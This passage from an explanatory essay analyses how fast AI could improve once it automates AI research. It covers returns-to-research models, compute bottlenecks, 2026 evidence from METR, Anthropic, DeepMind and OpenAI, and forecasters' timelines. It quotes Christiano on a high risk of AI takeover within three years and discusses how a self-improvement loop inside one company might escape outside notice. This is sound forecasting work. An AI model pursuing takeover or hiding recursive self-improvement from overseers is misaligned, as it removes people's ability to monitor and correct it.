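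In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that "Will it be me?" sometimes has no answer and isn't the important question anyway. He imagined a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells, ending with a copy of Greta Garbo. He no longer exists at the far end, but he thought it absurd that a few cells could make the difference between life and death. For Parfit, what matters is how much memory, character and intention carries over, and this comes in degrees. On this view, duplicates are strange but not a disaster, and nobody needs to identify the month in which Dave stops being himself.

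Parfit's view is the most useful of these for thinking about merger, because it replaces a question nobody can answer with one that people could partly investigate. It offers only limited comfort, since the connections between a person in 2030 and an intelligence a million times larger in 2045 might be very weak, even if each month's version closely resembled the one before.

This also makes it harder to treat each step as freely accepted. Dave had an ordinary human brain when he agreed to the first operation, but by the time he agrees to the sixty-first, he already does 60% of his thinking with circuits, which may come from the company selling him the next 1%.

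## Do returns to AI research rise or fall as AI takes it over?

How much time people would have to merge with machines, or to pass laws about them, depends on how fast AI improves once it does its own research. Bostrom's relation between effort and difficulty can't be used to predict that speed, because neither term has a unit. Forecasters have since borrowed a quantity from growth economics that researchers can at least try to measure, called the *returns to research*, or r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If r stays above 1, better software can keep speeding up research even without more chips, which would make a hard takeoff much more likely. If r is below 1, this feedback slows down, and any lasting acceleration needs more chips and more money.

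### A model with two equations

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do with it, and let R be all the research effort so far. Both start at 1. By the definition of r,

S = R^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Better software lets those chips do more research, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S:

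dR/dt = cS

where c is a constant. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers shows how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If r is 2, the second needs 1.41 times as much work but has twice the workforce, so it takes 71% as long. The doubling times (4 months, 2.8, 2, 1.4 and so on) never add up to more than 4 / (1 − 0.71), or about 14 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the limit is about 37 months. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, so the total has no limit and there is no explosion.

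| r | Time to 32 times the efficiency | Time to about 1,000 times | Time to about a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.7 | 40 months | 18 years | 366 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, even when r is 2, where each doubling takes 41% more work than the one before. An explosion only requires that the difficulty grow more slowly than the workforce.

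Taken literally, the first two rows end in infinite efficiency. In the top row, the twentieth doubling would take about four hours, less time than a serious training run. Every task also requires some minimum amount of calculation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, point out that no software will make a basic calculator think like a top expert. They put the ceiling on efficiency between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

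The starting speed can matter as much as r. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months and that full automation would make this 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about 11 days. They also assume that researchers get in each other's way and that extra labour can achieve only so much without extra chips. With their median assumptions, these limits mean that when r is 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, instead of 89%. Most of the speed in their typical case therefore comes from the initial jump.

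A fizzle can also be dangerous if it starts fast. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and AI can already do the work of an AI researcher. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. An r below 1 is therefore not enough to show that AI will spread slowly.

### Older equations that end in infinity

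Substituting the first equation into the second gives dR/dt = cR^r, a form much older than the current debate. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg finds this equation or something close to it in many models of technology, population and economic growth. If r is above 1, R reaches infinity on a particular date.

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled a community of human and artificial computer scientists whose growth shortened the doubling time of computing power per dollar. If AI starts at nearly human ability, his equations reach infinity after 4.6 years at one level of spending and after 21.5 years at a hundredth of that level. Kurzweil's equations give exponential growth at a rising rate without reaching infinity, but only because he assumes that computing resources grow on a fixed schedule. Sandberg asks why growing knowledge would not also speed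 up the growth of computing resources, which would make the equations reach infinity again.

Hanson modelled two million years of economic history as three periods of steady exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. This fitted better than a single curve heading for infinity, and it suggests that a new and much faster period could begin without a runaway feedback loop.

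A model can fit past growth closely and still predict future growth badly. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model that projected an infinite world population by 2026. Population had closely followed the model's curve, but growth departed from it in the 1970s. Sandberg thinks a model like this can still be useful because the infinity marks the point where something the model leaves out takes over, as it does in theories of gravity. The model can't show what that missing factor is, or how far growth will go before it takes over.

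### Estimates of r

The best data come from chess. Stockfish is a chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how much stronger each one makes it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them, and measures research effort by the number of tests. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above or below 1.

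| Field | Central estimate of r | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | A detailed record of tests and gains |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | One average growth rate |
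| The whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Research effort and productivity |

For the four fields in the middle, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement, which it compared with growth in the number of people publishing papers. None of the four resulting estimates is significantly above 1. The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is based on how much computation developers need to train a system, whereas the model above depends on how much work a trained system does per chip.

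Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, think these figures leave out a lot. Better software gives models new abilities as well as making them cheaper, and improvements made after the main training run multiply the earlier gains. They estimate r at roughly 1 to 4, but lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stops growing.

Davidson and Houlden's later estimate shows how much judgement goes into such a number. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8 because models that are cheaper to train can also be more capable. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware and would no longer have new scales to work with. They then lower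 it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030.

The result is close to their starting value, but only because large corrections happen to cancel. Without the first doubling, the same steps end at about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden accept a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and see about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. They also see about a 60% chance that software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten. These are years at the recent pace, when chips and software were both improving. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

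### Whether research runs short of chips

AI systems that do research need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. Nearly all the estimates above come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the additional chips.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) try to separate the two using OpenAI figures since late 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell by about two-thirds each year. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. On these figures, 1.7 doublings of input a year produced 1.6 doublings of efficiency, so r is just under 1. For a scenario in which compute stops growing and only labour increases, they divide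 r by three, which lowers this estimate to about 0.3 and also brings their estimates based on counting papers below 1.

Their calculation still lets extra labour help indefinitely. A stricter version treats experiments and labour as poor substitutes, like ovens and bakers. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a mixture of inputs can produce. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the research labour, with both equal to 1 today. In the simplest form, research effort is

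F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing, and F can never exceed ½^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 2 if ρ is −1, 4 if it is −0.5 and 32 if it is −0.2. The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gets a similar figure for the last case: an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. With any negative ρ, the loop must eventually fizzle however high r is, because research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. The practical question is how much happens first, and a ceiling of 2 is very different from a ceiling of 30.

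History gives some reason to favour the higher ceilings. The ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were very poor substitutes, the scarcer one should have become a hard limit by now. In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the post's author found this argument compelling and took it as a reason to put ρ above −0.2 in the simple model, but thought it weaker against a version in which the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the training of the best models.

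In reply to that version, Davidson and Houlden point out that the number of such experiments a company can run has not risen, even though it has bought more chips, because the best models have also grown. If those are the experiments that count, software has been improving quickly without an increase in their number. However, each experiment was larger than the last, and the increase in size may itself have produced some of the progress.

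There is evidence that the efficiency gain from an invention can grow as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Getting the larger gain only required training a larger model. Such gains would stop if training runs stopped growing. They also make it harder to do research through small experiments, which can miss most of an idea's value.

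Small tests can still be very informative. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better software also reduces the compute each test needs, and abundant AI researchers could catch bugs before a test starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Training time need not be a fixed limit. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can make the next model ten times as large and still finish in a third of the time.

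AI researchers seem to expect compute to matter less than Ho and Whitfill's weights suggest. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the same cut would reduce research effort by nearly 80%. The researchers were guessing about a situation none of them was in, but budget shares are also indirect evidence of what limits research.

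Even the speed of recent software progress is uncertain enough to change the answer. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply a threefold gain a year. The preferred estimate in Epoch AI's post, which includes work done after the main training run, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At tenfold, Ho and Whitfill's method would give an r of about 2, or 0.7 with compute fixed. At fiftyfold, r with compute fixed would be about 1.1.

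Chips will probably not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth can explode if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. That looks more like a soft takeoff, since outsiders could see much of the new investment.

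### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but disputes that it will then improve as fast as defenders of the singularity expect. They expect intelligence to keep growing at an exponential or faster rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and thinks nobody has supplied it.

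Thorstad's most important argument compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Agricultural research spending in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. To keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, the industry had to make up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing the research to AI would not remove it.

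These examples show that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion is still possible, and the chip example is even evidence for one. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose roughly 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Forethought reports estimates of about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for recent AI chips, though it thinks they may be somewhat high. If chips had been able to design and build their own successors without waiting for factories, progress would have accelerated enormously. Drugs, crops and the low r for the whole US economy support Thorstad's argument better, and it isn't obvious which of these examples AI research will resemble as it matures.

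Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long high returns would last. Chalmers had supported the idea that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent machine by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad objects that this is only one point on the curve, from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The estimates of r have the same weakness, because no one can tell from data covering the past decade or so what r will be after software has improved a thousandfold.

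He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The comparison depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every extra 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The loop depends on how much research the same chips can do, which neither ratings nor test scores measure directly. But the argument exposes a gap in the simple model, which treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little.

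Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical limits and bottlenecks, and his reasoning about bottlenecks is the same as in Amdahl's law. His case is strong against intelligence that climbs through many orders of magnitude without slowing down, but much weaker against a burst that lasts a year or two. A burst that fit ten years of AI research into one would still be fast enough to overwhelm a legislature. Davidson and Houlden also expect limits to stop the explosion, but they still think several years of progress in one year is more likely than not.

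### How to measure r with the chips held fixed

The most useful measurement would be r in a laboratory where AI does the research and compute stays fixed. In the simple model, timing two successive doublings would be enough to estimate it. If the first takes 4 months and the second 3.5, r is about 1.24 and progress is speeding up. If the second takes 4.5 months, r is about 0.85 and progress is slowing down. Because these outcomes differ by only one month, the measurements would have to be far better than today's, which can't distinguish a twofold gain a year from a fiftyfold one. Detecting a fall in r would also take more than two doublings.

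By then AI would already be doing all the research, but Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that could begin sooner. A company could give its researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much each group improves the software. If groups with a tenth of the chips do nearly as well, compute is only a weak bottleneck. The company could also check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of recent progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. One reader of their post doubted that these experiments would add much to ordinary machine learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing each part of a researcher's job. That would help predict when AI can take over the research, but not whether research would then accelerate. Ho and Whitfill don't expect their experiments to settle the question either,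 partly because testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as training one of the best models, and very few companies have that much.

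## What measurements of AI research in 2026 show

In the autumn of 2026 the leading AI companies released some evidence about the pace of their own research. It bears on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it isn't enough to determine the value of r, because none of it holds the number of chips fixed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models.

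METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

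That interval covers only the scatter around one trend line. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave METR values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

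METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

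Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate r. Much of it was ambiguous even to people who saw it. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

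One reason to trust the headline figure is that Anthropic's own estimate was close to it. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its Risk Report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also said that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

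If METR is right, the feedback loop that both takeoff narratives require has started in at least one company. This is the best evidence so far against the view that AI research will stay slow because ideas get harder to find. It doesn't yet favour a hard takeoff over a soft one, since a doubling leaves plenty of time to react unless it leads to further doublings.

### A jump, a delayed gain or a feedback loop

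AECI might have risen faster for other reasons. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, previously its largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump with Mythos, and no other change of pace, could explain the data from released models alone. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that explanation hard to maintain.

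A combination of a one-time jump and faster growth still fits METR's data. When dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because a company gets the gain from a larger model once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the score every month.

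The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, suggests an alternative that is more worrying for anyone who relies on METR's figure. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. The usual explanation is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Both companies progressed at a roughly steady rate before and after their speedups. If AI agents had caused a separate acceleration on top of the one from reasoning training, the best scores in the industry should by now be rising four times as fast as at the start, and they aren't.

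METR's lower figure for all developers combined fits this reading, because the rest of the industry had already sped up before October 2025. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, but Anthropic removed the reasons from the public version. A steady slope through 2027 would support nostalgebraist's view, while a second steepening would be hard to explain as late reasoning training.

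Industry-wide totals can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to account for more of the total.

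### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. The inference has four steps, each with its own assumption:

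1. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled because of AI. This takes METR's central estimates at face value and treats a steady rise in the index as steady growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
2. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to add 1.5 doublings of effective compute a year, three in total. Twice that is six. Compute still adds 1.5, so algorithms have to add 4.5, three times as many as before. If algorithms used to add two of the three doublings, they now have to add five, or 2.5 times as many. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
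3. Labour and the compute for experiments matter about equally, and only labour has sped up. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
4. Ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need more help than at the start merely to maintain it. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

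A tenfold speed-up here is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day outside the company. This differs from having ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had defined this kind of speed-up earlier in the year, when Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. In Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought that even a true fourfold speed-up was very unlikely.

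Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, surprisingly close to the calculated figure. These reports are weak support for it because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and much of what they do with an AI agent may be work they would otherwise have skipped. The squaring in step 3 also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. For example, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would need labour to be only about three times as fast.

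Cotra's larger worry is that the process compounds, because faster researchers produce better AI, which makes them faster still. A simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. It assumes that nothing else becomes scarce, but compute for experiments is the most obvious thing that could run short.

### How much of the speed-up came from more chips

Tadepalli (2026) disputes step 3 in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI helps researchers produce ideas several times as fast, a sensible company will buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments.

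Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is compute for research. Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive. On its own, this speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If research compute is available at a constant price, the company does best by quadrupling that as well, which adds a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Together they make progress four times as fast, and on a logarithmic scale labour deserves 55% of the credit and compute 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% still due to other causes.

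The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic has to find chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If each doubling of research compute makes the next unit much more expensive, the company will buy less of it, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli estimates that the price would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling to bring that share back up to 80%. A company that was slow to move its chips could produce the same result, but only if research compute had doubled less than a third as many times as labour. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading laboratory neglected the allocation of its chips for a year.

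There is no public figure for Anthropic's research compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts its total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is enough money to expand experiments. But the total includes training models and serving customers, and compute that grows fourfold every year does not explain an acceleration unless research got a larger share or the growth sped up.

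The table shows how much the answer depends on this. It assumes that training compute and algorithms contributed equally to progress in the past, and it leaves out step 4, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The middle column gives labour and research compute equal weight, as Cotra does.

| Overall speed-up | Labour speed-up needed if research compute stays on its old path | Labour speed-up needed if research compute rises in step with labour |
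|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 |

Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold speed-up, which is incompatible with the right-hand column. If labour and research compute had both risen 12-fold, overall progress would be about 6.5 times as fast as before, far faster than anything METR found. So either the staff are exaggerating, research compute has lagged well behind, or ideas have become much harder to find.

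It is fair to credit AI with causing the extra compute too, since nobody would have bought it without AI to generate the experiments. But separating the two still matters for prediction, because a loop that needs more chips in every round is harder to hide inside one company than a loop of software alone. Tadepalli's reply therefore favours the soft takeoff narrative, and Tadepalli also sees it as a reason for regulators to restrict research compute.

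### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

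In an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by contrast called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts may not conflict. AI could be a major factor in the gains while the index keeps rising in a straight line, if it is supplying the extra effort that a laboratory needs as ideas get harder to find. DeepMind's models may also have improved between the collection of data for the October report and the interview. Still, the report deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer figures, because it describes a measured trend and an executive who talks about self-improvement is also advertising a product.

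DeepMind's experience is the best evidence from these months for a slow spread, or at least against an imminent explosion, because a wealthy laboratory handed most of its coding to AI and did not move noticeably faster. This also makes the share of code that AI writes a weaker sign of takeoff. But if DeepMind really is behind Anthropic in using AI for research, a gap could open between the two companies, which would be evidence for a hard takeoff.

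### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 22 November. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

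OpenAI tested 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Based on the usual relationship between compute and loss, one would have expected a slowdown.

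The sevenfold acceleration looks like an explosion partly because it followed an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from later stages of training. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

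gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that this accounts for most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, ordinary human research piled up and then arrived together, along with computing power that had been waiting for it. Spreading the fall since February over the two stalled years as well gives about 0.06 a year. That is still more than twice the earlier rate, but the earlier rate is low largely because of the stall.

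The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score without any change in ability. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result.

Even a perfectly measured loss would miss much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while Epoch AI's index and METR's own did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional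 output.

The loss data are therefore weaker evidence for a takeoff than the sevenfold figure suggests. But they also weaken one argument for a slow spread, that pretraining had run out of room to improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. If gw is right and AI contributes little, the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone.

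### How forecasters read the evidence

The AI Futures Project reacted most strongly. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon becoming superintelligent. The group's members later moved their forecasts back. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

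In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the project's timeline back to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's assessment. They estimate that AI alone now multiplies the speed of progress by 1.7, which puts the world five months ahead of their original scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

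They tried several methods of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher:

- If models keep improving their judgement about research at the recent pace, with no further acceleration, it arrives in July or September 2027.
- If the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do keeps growing on its current path, it arrives in late 2027.
- If staff reports of their own speed-up keep rising exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.
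- When they keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May makes the predictions later.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company over about a year. They also depend on how the dispute over research compute is resolved. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With Tadepalli's 44%, the factor is 2^0.44, or about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues say that they posted quickly and have not worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

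Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), worries that some people are overreacting and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cited AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind.

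Christiano's warning is about control of AI rather than its ability. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Mowshowitz reports that, in a podcast with Patel, Christiano thought a takeover possible within six to twelve months. Christiano is the best-known defender of a soft takeoff, which could still be dangerous and happen soon.

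Erdil, who expects broad economic change to take much longer, gave his figures in another Patel podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran in April and May, before METR's assessment and most of the year's results in mathematics.

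| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
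| Christiano | AI takes over | High risk within three years |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |

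These forecasts differ more than the opinions behind them because they are about different milestones. An AI that can do all of a laboratory's research in 2027 might still be unable to replace every lawyer and manager for years, so someone who expected a long delay between the two could accept both the first forecast and the last. The AI Futures Project expects a short delay because it thinks AIs doing research would quickly build whatever is missing. That fits a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff with a very fast finish. The panel's dates are closer to a slow spread.

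Some disagreement remains. The panel's milestone is easier in one respect than AI better than any expert, yet its median date is two decades later than the dates Patel and the AI Futures Project give for something harder. The panel is broad and includes people with proven records, but a poll from April can't reflect evidence from November. Asking the panel the same question again would show how much of the gap was due to timing.

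### What 2027 could settle

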